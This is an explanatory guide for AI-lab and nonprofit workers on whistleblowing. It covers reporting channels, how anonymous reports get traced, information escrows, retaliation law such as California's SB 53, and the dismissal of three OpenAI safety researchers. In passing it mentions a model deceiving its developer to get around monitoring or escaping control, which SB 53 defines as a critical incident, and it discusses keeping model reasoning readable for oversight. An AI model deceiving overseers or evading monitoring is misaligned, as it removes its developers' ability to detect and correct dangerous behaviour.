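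Many lawyers who represent whistleblowers work for a share of any award or settlement. This helps people who can't pay by the hour, but it also makes a securities case more attractive to lawyers than a warning about a dangerous model where no law was broken. A worker with that kind of warning may have to look for a nonprofit lawyer or pay for advice.

### Matching the concern to the recipient

The deadlines below usually run from the date of the incident. When a worker could report to more than one recipient, the shortest deadline matters most.

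| Concern | Where to take it | Deadline | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment or discrimination in the US | EEOC | 180 or 300 days | No |
| The same in California, including at small nonprofits | Civil Rights Department | 3 years | No |
| Punishment for joint complaints about pay or conditions in the US | National Labor Relations Board | 6 months | No |
| Unpaid wages in California | Labor Commissioner | Usually 3 years | No |
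| Unsafe working conditions in California | Cal/OSHA | Within 6 months | Yes |
| Discrimination or unfair dismissal in Britain | Acas, then an employment tribunal | 3 months less a day, until the 6-month limit applies | No |
| Serious misconduct by a charity's leaders | Charity Commission, or a US state attorney general | None fixed | Usually, but harder to follow up |
| Catastrophic risk, or a broken safety framework, at a lab in California | State attorney general | None fixed | Caller's identity confidential at first |
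| Breach of the EU's AI Act | European AI Office's tool | None fixed | Yes |
| Misleading investors about safety | SEC | None fixed for a tip; 90 days to claim a reward | Yes, through a lawyer if seeking a reward |
| Technical doubt about a model or test | AIWI's Third Opinion, or an evaluator if the employer permits it | None | Yes at AIWI; unlikely with an evaluator |
| Danger that breaks no law | A lawyer first, then possibly a journalist | None | Possible, but reporters usually want to know the source |

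## How anonymous reporting works and how identities are exposed

OpenAI, Anthropic and several regulators accept anonymous reports. The tools for sending them can hide a name, a phone number or a computer's location, but employers often recognise the author from what the report describes.

### What each tool hides

With a third-party hotline, the worker phones or writes to an outside company, which passes the complaint to the employer without the worker's name. The hotline company may still know the caller's number, so the worker has to trust that it won't share it and that no court will order it to.

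A two-way portal also lets the employer reply. The worker types the report into a website, which issues a case number and a password. The investigator posts questions under that number, and the worker logs in to answer them. The investigator can find out, for example, which test went missing without learning who noticed. If the worker loses the password or never logs in again, the questions go unanswered.

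OpenAI says it can't access the Integrity Line's metadata, such as the time and internet address of a connection. But its policy also links to the line through what looks like an internal shortcut. An employee who clicks the shortcut on a work laptop might leave a trace in OpenAI's own network logs, even if the hotline company shares no data with OpenAI.

The Tor network passes a message through several volunteer-run computers, none of which knows both who sent it and where it is going. The recipient can't see where the message came from, and the sender's network can't see which site they visited, though it can usually see that they used Tor. In 2013 a Harvard student sent a bomb hoax through Tor over the university's wifi. Harvard found from its logs that he had used Tor in the hours before, and he confessed when the FBI questioned him. AIWI calls reports sent through its own Tor form "virtually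 untraceable". That is a fair description of the connection, but Tor would not protect someone whose work laptop records the screen.

Encrypted messaging apps such as Signal scramble messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decode them. The recipient still sees the sender's account, and both devices may keep a copy of the message. Encryption doesn't protect those copies once someone unlocks the phone for an investigator. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their phones.

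With all of these tools, the worker's choice of device matters a great deal. Before visitors deposit anything, Psst, the nonprofit with an encrypted "digital safe", warns them that if they are on a work device, their employer may already have logged the visit. It tells those visitors to leave, clear the browser's stored data and come back on a device with no employer software, which rules out a personal phone with a work app on it.

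The table includes information escrow, a service that holds a report until a set condition is met, such as a second matching report.

| Tool | What it hides, and from whom | Who may still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party hotline | Name and phone number, from the employer | The hotline company |
| Two-way portal | Name and internet address, from the employer | The portal company, or the employer if the worker uses a work device |
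| Form reached through Tor | The sender's location, from the recipient; the site visited, from the sender's network | Anyone who can see the sender's screen |
| Encrypted messaging | The message, from the app's operator and the employer's network | The recipient, and anyone who opens either device |
| Information escrow | The report, from the employer, until the condition is met | Whoever holds the key |

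### How the content of a report identifies its author

An anonymity set is the group of people who could, on the known facts, have made an anonymous report. Suppose an engineer believes a team leader left failed tests out of a safety report, and writes to the hotline quoting a document that 40 people have seen. The engineer also mentions a remark from a meeting that only 10 of those people attended. Only two of the 10 worked on the project named in the hotline report, so the anonymity set shrinks to two. A manager who remembers which of them objected at the meeting will probably conclude that this person wrote the report.

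If the manager picks the wrong one, a colleague who never complained may lose a promotion and have no idea why.

In a nonprofit of eight people, an anonymous complaint about the founder can only come from the other seven. If it includes one detail that fits a quarter of the staff and another that fits a fifth, the two together would almost certainly identify the author. Software can't prevent this, and even one detail may be enough if only one or two people witnessed the incident.

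An employer can quickly identify a leaker from records it already has, as an American case shows. In 2017 journalists showed officials a copy of a secret intelligence report to check that it was genuine. According to the FBI's affidavit, the agency that produced the report found that six people had printed it, and that only one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had email contact with the news outlet from a work computer.

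Workers can increase the number of people who could have sent a report by leaving out details, but this gives the investigator less information, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. Workers can sometimes avoid this problem by telling the investigator where to look. The engineer could leave out the remark at the meeting and suggest comparing all of last month's test logs with the published safety report, a check that many people could have proposed. Paraphrasing a document is safer than attaching a copy, because files can contain the name of whoever saved or downloaded them.

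In its appendix for the European Union, OpenAI promises to protect a reporter's name and "information from which their identity may be directly or indirectly deduced", unless the reporter consents or the law requires disclosure. In South Korea, OpenAI says it may have to confirm the identity of someone who reports harassment, so an employee there should check whether they can stay anonymous before relying on it.

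### OpenAI's reported use of ChatGPT to trace leaks

In February 2026 The Information reported, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI was using a custom version of ChatGPT to look for people who talked to the press (Palazzolo, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news story about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to this version, which can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. It looks for files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

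It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The Decoder's account includes no reply from the company. AIWI lists the tool in its casebook as established fact, which is too strong for a story with one unnamed source. AIWI's conclusion that anonymity "is not a fixed condition" would be true even if the story were wrong, because security staff can compare news articles with access records by hand.

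Software makes it practical to check who had access to the information in every story. If a tenth of a 4,500-person company could see the information in one article, there are 450 possible sources. If investigators assume that the same person was behind two more articles, each using information that a tenth of the staff could see, the list falls to 45 and then to four or five. This assumes that access to each piece of information is unrelated to access to the others. In practice, the same teams see many of the same documents, so the list would shrink more slowly.

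The person who talked may not be on the list, because people also learn things in casual conversation. The list is therefore a poor basis for dismissing someone, though it may be enough for a manager to start treating them differently.

Such a search could help catch someone selling model designs, but it could equally help identify the source of a story about skipped safety tests.

Staff might also wonder whether OpenAI could use such a tool to identify people who report to its own hotline. Its policy promises to respect requests for anonymity, and nobody appears to have reported OpenAI using a tool this way. But an investigator who can't see the hotline's metadata could still search Slack for an unusual phrase from a report. OpenAI could resolve this by expressly forbidding such searches. Until it does, people who use the hotline are safer if they don't repeat sentences they have written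 at work.

### How an information escrow works

People with the same complaint may all stay silent because nobody wants to be first. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed a way around this, mainly for sexual harassment at universities. A lone accuser often has only their word against the accused's, and can't know whether other victims exist or would come forward.

In one design, a victim gives a detailed account to an independent service, which keeps it secret. If a second person submits an account about the same individual, the service sends both to the authorities as formal complaints. Otherwise, the first account stays secret, though the victim can file it as an ordinary complaint at any time.

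This kind of escrow protects people from having to accuse someone alone, but the authorities learn both accusers' names once the service releases the accounts.

The secrecy also improves the evidence. Depositors don't know whether they are first or second, so they are unlikely to be copying an accusation they have heard about. If two people who have never met describe the same odd behaviour, an investigator has good reason to believe them. While memories are fresh, the service can also ask for dates, messages and witnesses that a worried person might not think to record in a diary.

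Ayres and Unkovic thought the service should forward matching accounts automatically rather than let the accusers decide. Giving accusers the choice might attract more deposits, but someone could also invent a complaint to find out who else had made one. For the same reason, they slightly favoured barring people from withdrawing a deposit for a year or two. A victim who has left the country or reconciled with the person they accused might reasonably object to this restriction.

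### How often an escrow would release reports

Suppose five workers have had the same experience with a manager. Each deposits a report with probability 0.4, and the escrow releases the reports when it has at least two. It releases nothing if nobody deposits a report or if exactly one person does. The chance of release is therefore:

1 − 0.6⁵ − (5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴) = 0.66, or 66 per cent.

If the probability that each worker deposits a report halves to 0.2, the chance of release falls by more than half, from 66 to 26 per cent. Trust in the service therefore matters a lot. Requiring three reports instead of two would cut the chance from 66 to 32 per cent at the higher probability and from 26 to 6 per cent at the lower one.

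The odds of a match are better for someone who has already decided to deposit a report, because only one of the other four has to do the same. The chance is 87 per cent if each of the others deposits with probability 0.4, and 59 per cent if that probability is 0.2.

These figures assume that the five decide independently. But colleagues read the same news and fear the same boss, so the dismissal of a critic might deter several of them at once. In the extreme case, where either all five deposit or none does, the chance of release falls to 40 per cent in the first example and 20 per cent in the second.

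The number of people affected also matters. In the nonprofit of eight, perhaps only two people have worked directly for the founder. Both would have to deposit a report, and if each has a 0.4 probability of doing so, the chance that both do is 16 per cent.

Ayres and Unkovic ran a more detailed simulation, in which a harasser has between one and four victims and a tenth of victims would complain openly without an escrow. Offering an escrow raised the average chance of an investigation from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent. About three quarters of the deposited accounts were never matched. When the escrow required three accounts, 97.1 per cent were never released. The inputs came from informally asking professors and students what they thought victims would do, so the direction of these results is more useful than the exact numbers.

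An escrow can also make things worse. Someone who would have complained openly may deposit an account instead and wait for a match that never comes. In the simulation, people who harassed only one victim became slightly safer. When 70 per cent of victims would have complained openly anyway, the escrow slightly reduced investigations overall. Escrows are most useful where open complaints are rare and the same wrong affects several people. They could easily suit cases of skipped safety tests at a large lab, since many engineers may know about them, but are poorly suited to the case of a founder who mistreats one assistant every few years.

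A matching service is likely to produce few matches until many people use it. Ayres and Unkovic describe a Nebraska scheme that compared secret settlement offers from the two sides in a lawsuit. Litigants deposited 252 offers, and only one case settled that way.

### Psst's version

Psst opened its safe to tech and government workers in January 2025. People can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, or ask for their report to stay encrypted unless someone else reports something similar. They can also store a dated record that they share with nobody, which could later help show what they knew and when.

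Psst's lawyers look for matching reports by comparing labels that give the organisation, the department and the type of concern. When two reports seem to match, a lawyer decrypts them to check, then contacts each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless they later agree to work together. People can give Psst an anonymous email address, but it can't act without some way to reach them.

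Unlike the service that Ayres and Unkovic proposed, Psst sends nothing to the authorities automatically. A match only leads to legal advice, and anyone can withdraw at any point. This is better for workers whose circumstances may have changed since they wrote their reports, but it also means a match may lead to no further action.

A larger difference is the kind of complaint Psst seeks. It says that a toxic manager, or discrimination that isn't systemic, is usually a matter for an employment lawyer or a workers' group, and it tries to refer people to one. This kind of escrow was invented mainly because of harassment, but Psst's safe may not be meant for someone harassed at a small AI nonprofit.

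Workers also have to trust Psst's lawyers, who hold the decryption key to every report. TIME noted that someone could sue Psst for the key, and that a website is slightly easier to attack than an app like Signal. Psst says it would fight any demand for the key, and that an intruder would find only garbled text in its database. But it also says it leaves the company name and area of work unencrypted for its legal team. Psst should explain whether an intruder could read those details, because they could identify someone on a team of five.

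Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) has built prototypes that would reduce the need for this trust. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes one that encrypts each report and splits it into fragments held on separate servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough matching reports have arrived, so the operator of a single server couldn't read a report alone.

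ASML also wants people to be able to prove where they work without giving their name. In one method, an employee sends a harmless-looking shopping list containing a unique code from their work email, and a digital signature confirms that the message came from the company's system. The employer may well keep a copy, and an employee who emails a shopping list to a stranger could look suspicious in a leak investigation. Another method checks that the person is on the company's network while disguising whom they are contacting. This method conflicts with Psst's own advice to stay off work networks.

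Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, that the nonprofit received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 from people who used a trial version of the safe. Those 55 people were spread across the technology industry and the American government, so the chance that two worked at the same lab and had the same worry is probably small. Someone with an urgent concern would do better to ask Psst for a lawyer at once. It aims to arrange a meeting within five days.

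### What anonymity costs

Anonymous reports are harder to investigate. An investigator can't watch the sender react to a difficult question, or easily tell whether the sender saw the event or heard about it from a friend. This matters less for a technical concern than for an account of what a manager said in private, because a test log is just as convincing whoever sends it.

Anonymous accusers can also lose credibility because they risk less by lying. Ayres and Unkovic cite a Yale committee that recommended in 2010 against setting up a website or hotline to encourage anonymous reports of sexual misconduct. The committee thought that named but confidential reports were more useful to the complainant and the university, and worried that an anonymous option would discourage people from making them. That may be right where people trust the institution, but people who don't trust it often won't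 report at all unless they can do so anonymously.

Anonymous reporting can also harm the accused, who may not learn enough to defend themselves. One person with two email addresses can pose as two accusers. An escrow might also release a detailed account written three years earlier, when the accused no longer remembers the week it describes. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people deposit their own version of an awkward encounter in case a complaint follows. They concede that this wouldn't help someone accused of an event that never happened, because that person would have had no reason to write anything down.

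Ayres and Unkovic worry that investigators who get used to matched complaints will take a single complaint less seriously, which would in effect let someone harass one person without consequences. Any organisation that uses an escrow should investigate single complaints as carefully as it would without one.

Anonymity can also weaken a worker's legal position. Someone who sues over retaliation generally has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report. OpenAI's definition of retaliation similarly covers action taken against people "because" they used their rights under the policy. If a manager guesses correctly and tells nobody, the worker can use the portal password to prove that they wrote the report, but not that the manager knew.

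In American harassment cases, an employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that it had a reasonable complaints procedure and that the worker unreasonably failed to use it. Storing an account of the harassment in an outside escrow, where the employer has never seen it, probably wouldn't count as using the procedure.

A worker who reported anonymously can identify themselves later, if staying anonymous becomes the greater risk. For example, if their manager suddenly starts treating them differently, they could ask a lawyer about telling the compliance team in writing that they made the report. The company could then hardly deny knowing who made it, but the letter would do little to prove the reason for anything that happened before it arrived.

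## Legal protection against retaliation

A manager who finds out who made a report can sometimes legally dismiss that person. Laws against retaliation forbid dismissal for some reasons, but each law covers only certain workers, subjects and recipients of reports. Two colleagues who raise the same concern can therefore have very different rights.

### What a worker has to prove

Suppose an engineer tells the compliance team that they believe a team leader left failed tests out of a safety report, and loses their job two months later. To win a retaliation claim, the engineer would usually have to show that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew about it and then harmed them in some way, and that the disclosure helped to cause that harm.

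Most of these laws require only that the engineer's belief about the tests was reasonable, so someone who honestly misread a log can still win.

It can be harder to prove that a large company knew about a complaint, because the company may argue that the executive who signed the dismissal had never heard of it. That defence is weaker if the executive relied on a bad review from a team leader who knew about the complaint.

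Dismissal, demotion and pay cuts clearly count as harm to a worker, but a few cold looks in a meeting don't. In discrimination cases, the US Supreme Court asks whether the treatment might have deterred a reasonable worker from complaining. Taking someone off a major launch could well meet that test at a lab where careers depend on launches.

Most retaliation cases depend on whether the complaint caused the punishment. Managers seldom write down that they are punishing someone for complaining, so workers rely on timing, good reviews from before the complaint, and how the company treated colleagues who made similar mistakes. For many kinds of protected complaint, California presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days. The employer can rebut this presumption, or avoid it by waiting until the 90 days have passed.

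### How the burden of proof shifts

Under federal discrimination law, the worker first presents enough evidence to suggest retaliation. The employer then gives a lawful reason for the dismissal, such as missed deadlines, and the worker has to persuade the court that this reason is a pretext for retaliation. The worker must also prove that the employer would have kept them on if they had not complained.

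California's 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, is more favorable to workers. Under the text passed by the Legislature, workers have to show only that retaliation was more likely than not "a contributing factor" in the employer's action against them. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This means showing that the claim is highly probable, a much higher standard than "more likely than not".

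The difference matters most when an employer had mixed motives. If the engineer did miss two deadlines, and the court can't tell whether the company would have dismissed them for that alone, the engineer loses under the federal discrimination rule and wins under SB 53.

A worker who wins can typically recover lost pay and sometimes get their job back. SB 53 also lets the court order the employer to pay the worker's legal fees. The worker can ask for an early injunction, and the judge must consider whether the employer's conduct would deter other employees from using their rights. An injunction stays in force during an appeal, so a lab can't use the appeal to outlast the worker, but it may still discipline the worker for something unrelated.

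California can fine a lab up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's safety rules, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Because $10,000 is very little to a big lab, the worker's lawsuit is the greater risk to it.

### Which labs, employees and dangers SB 53 covers

SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to any company, whatever its revenue, that has trained, or started to train, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that threshold. The list is nearly a year old, and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and Meta have very probably passed it too.

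AI safety nonprofits don't train models on that scale, so SB 53 doesn't protect their staff from retaliation. That includes people at outside evaluators such as METR, even when they work inside a lab.

The protection for reporting dangers covers only "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include theft of a model's weights that causes harm, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The definition could include everyone in information security, because they help to prevent theft, or only the part of a safety team that works on catastrophes. A court may have to decide, and the first employee to test the definition will be taking a considerable risk.

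The danger must also be foreseeable, and a single incident must be enough to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so an employee worried about a lawful military use of a model can't rely on it for protection.

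Under SB 53, covered employees can report such a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The Institute for Law & AI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't protect people who go to a journalist, even if the danger is imminent.

Under SB 53, employees of large labs may use the internal anonymous channel in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them.

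### A safety researcher, a salesperson and a contractor

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. A model close to release gives expert-level instructions for making a pathogen, and the researcher tells their manager and the attorney general. SB 53 was written for cases like this and protects the researcher from retaliation.

If the researcher instead fears that criminals will use the model to attack hospital computers, those attacks fall outside SB 53's list of dangers, however many people might die, because a human would be directing them. The researcher would then need to show reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke a rule, for example by skipping a test for such attacks that it had promised in its safety framework.

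A salesperson at the same lab learns from a colleague that the company has published a false account of its biological-weapons tests. Managing critical incidents isn't part of the salesperson's job, so SB 53 would not protect a warning that the model is dangerous. But the state's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager, and SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The salesperson would therefore be much safer reporting the false account than warning that the model is dangerous.

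The third worker is a freelance red-teamer who gets tasks through a broker and finds the same pathogen problem as the researcher. Neither law protects genuine contractors, but the red-teamer could argue in court that they were an employee. California presumes that they were unless the hiring company proves otherwise. To do so, the company must show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business, which would be hard for a company that sells AI models or model testing. However, the employer might be the broker and not the lab. The red-teamer would also have to argue all this after the tasks had stopped coming.

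### The dispute over the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, limited this protection to employees in critical safety roles. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged in an analysis that the bill was narrowed in several ways "to address opposition concerns".

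Some early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network called the narrower scope concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause that much damage. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover ordinary safety hazards.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people could claim protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, but said it was a bold step to protect reports of practices that may be legal.

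Gandhi's argument supports limiting who can receive secrets, which SB 53 already does by leaving out the press. It is a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because a contractor who tells the attorney general about a dangerous model reveals no more than an employee would.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a foreseeable risk, so the safety researcher doesn't have to wait for an outbreak. The Public Press therefore went too far in saying that the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt. Three of the four critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered. As the newspaper noted, SB 53 doesn't mention companies taking back shares. But it bans retaliation without listing its forms, and cancelling someone's equity because they made a report would probably count.

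### Older laws that may reach further

California's general whistleblower statute has become more useful to lab workers because SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework legally binding. Any employee of the developer, including an accountant, can now report a breach of that framework as a violation of law. The statute puts the same heavy burden of proof on the employer as SB 53 does.

Discrimination law is usually the better tool for workplace harm. It protects people who complain about harassment or discrimination that they reasonably believed was unlawful, even if it turns out to have been lawful. Federal law caps damages for distress and punishment at $300,000, even for the largest employers, but California has no such cap. Neither state nor federal discrimination law protects a warning about a model, so an employee who has complained about both a manager's harassment and a skipped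 test would benefit from keeping separate records of the two complaints.

If several of xAI's annotators had jointly objected to viewing abuse material, federal labour law would probably have protected them, because viewing it was part of their work. It would have been less likely to protect a joint letter about Grok's danger to the public. Unlike most other American laws, it can also protect employees who take a dispute over working conditions to the press, but not if they knowingly lie or if they attack the product in a way unconnected with the dispute. It provides little compensation beyond lost pay.

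### Sarbanes-Oxley and companies that list shares

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud, including fraud on shareholders, to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Employees who face retaliation have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if it hasn't decided within 180 days of the complaint. They need to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, and in 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that they don't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. Employers can't force these cases into arbitration.

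Sarbanes-Oxley already protects staff at Google and Meta. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 but had not yet sold shares to the public. The protection normally begins only when the registration takes effect, usually just before trading starts. In September, OpenAI was planning to list within a year. Whether xAI's staff are protected depends on its owner, SpaceX, because the law also covers subsidiaries whose results a listed parent includes in its accounts. Employees can check on the SEC's public database whether their company or its parent has an effective registration and files annual reports.

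A stock market listing would not turn every safety concern into a securities case. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so an employee who only repeats that warning is unlikely to be exposing fraud. They would need more specific evidence, such as proof that the company told investors it had run a test when it had not.

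The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also protects people who report a possible securities violation to the SEC, including staff of labs that aren't publicly listed. It gives those who win a retaliation case double their lost pay. They must report to the SEC before the retaliation happens, so the Act doesn't protect an employee who has told only a manager.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal law protects private-sector workers simply for reporting that an AI system is dangerous. US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, would fill most of that gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report that a company has broken federal law in its AI work or failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security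 flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

Grassley's bill has no threshold of 50 deaths and applies regardless of the worker's job title, so a salesperson and a red-teamer could both report a pathogen problem under it. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version of the bill added contractors, but Grassley's original text already includes them.

The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. Bullock and Arnold note that it would not protect leaks to the press or watchdog groups, and probably would not cover highly speculative fears about future harm.

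Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court, with a jury, if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law with a 90-day deadline, so a worker who waited longer could lose the chance to sue. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists a six-year limit for bringing a claim, which could mislead someone who has just lost their job, because that limit applies to the court case and not to the initial complaint.

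The bill has had support from both parties since Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote to the chair of the Senate health and labour committee, which has to consider the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

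In late September, Grassley tried and failed to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked efforts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill may not have been one of them.

The Legal 500 reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November. Its terms will not protect workers until they become law. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it or add its terms to the defence bill before then. If it lapses, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will control both houses, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government makes the timing and scope of any AI law uncertain.

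### New York, the European Union and Britain

New York law already provides much of what the federal bill would. Since 2022 the state's general whistleblower law has protected employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. A serious risk to one person can be enough. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in emergencies or when they fear that someone will destroy evidence. When New York passed its frontier AI law in December 2025, lawmakers left whistleblowing to this older statute.

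The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives and colleagues whom an employer might punish in the whistleblower's place. The protection for relatives could matter a lot in a field where couples often work for the same few companies.

The directive also requires workers to prove less than SB 53 does. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had a proper reason. The directive lets workers report straight to an authority, and lets them go public without reporting first if the public faces imminent danger.

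The main limit of the EU Whistleblower Directive is that workers must reasonably believe a breach of EU law has occurred or is likely. Concerns about the most capable models can meet this condition because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher in a lab's Paris office who thinks the lab has not assessed those risks would probably be protected. Compensation varies by country because national laws put the directive into effect.

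Britain protects workers who make a disclosure that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and shows, for example, a crime, a broken legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. The law has expressly covered reports of sexual harassment since April 2026. It protects agency staff and many people who work personally under a contract, but not those who are genuinely in business for themselves.

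Telling the employer is enough to gain protection in Britain. A worker who goes to the press is protected only if they act reasonably and not for personal gain, and usually only if they have already raised the matter or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. In a dismissal case, the disclosure must be the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder to prove than California's "contributing factor". Compensation is unlimited. A Google DeepMind researcher in London who fears that a model could kill ten people is better protected than a colleague in California, provided the researcher can prove that the disclosure was the main reason they lost their job.

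| Law | Contractors | Danger that breaks no law | Going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Only catastrophic risks, and only for covered employees | No |
| California's general statute | No | No | No |
| New York | Yes, if individuals | Yes | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Sometimes, for a contractor's employees | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU directive | Yes | No | In limited cases |
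| Britain | Many | Yes, for health or safety | In limited cases |

### Whether federal law could override state protections

Congress can override state law (pre-emption), and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order can't repeal a state law by itself.

Lau and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would pre-empt some state AI laws, including SB 53. The proposal was awkward because Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53 a year earlier. After critics objected, the company said it would revise the pre-emption language.

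The draft Great American AI Act would block state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The draft also contains its own whistleblower protections. A lab could argue that the act would block SB 53's protections because they are part of a law on model development. A worker could reply that they are employment rules, and a court might have to decide. A reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill, would override only less strict state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Grassley's bill has no pre-emption clause.

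California's general statute, New York's whistleblower law and state discrimination law apply to every industry, so a federal ban on state AI laws would probably leave them in force. But pre-emption could weaken the California statute in practice. A salesperson's protection under that statute depends on having a violation to report, and if Congress cancelled SB 53's safety rules without replacing them, breaking a safety promise might no longer be a violation.

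## Dismissals disputed as retaliation

When a worker raises a concern and then loses their job, the two sides often agree on the order of events and disagree only about the reason for the dismissal. No court has decided that reason in any of the best-known disputes at AI labs, so outsiders have to judge these disputes from public statements, press reports and, in one case, a lawsuit.

### The three OpenAI researchers

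Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety of its models. In 2025, before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on a model's "chain of thought", the notes it writes while working through a problem. They argued that labs should keep these notes readable because they offer a rare view of how a model makes decisions. Wang was a co-author, along with senior people from several labs.

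In the summer of 2026 Balesni worried that new designs would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. In August he and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also removed company secrets from it before sending it to Greenblatt, the outside researcher OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with.

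Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and he told colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Wang was most worried about the speed of development. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, which carries an NPR report, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand lab employees signed a July letter calling for pacing.

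The three had been open about their views. The blogger Zvi quotes a post in which Balesni, while at OpenAI, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 per cent. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company had evidently tolerated a good deal of public criticism before it dismissed them.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The technique was a valuable trade secret and the kind of design Balesni had been arguing against, so investigators had an obvious reason to look at people like him. Within weeks, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others. Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.

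The security staff then examined the researchers' phones. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their conversations with Greenblatt, so that the messages were deleted automatically after a chosen time. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but would not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. Both say that OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages.

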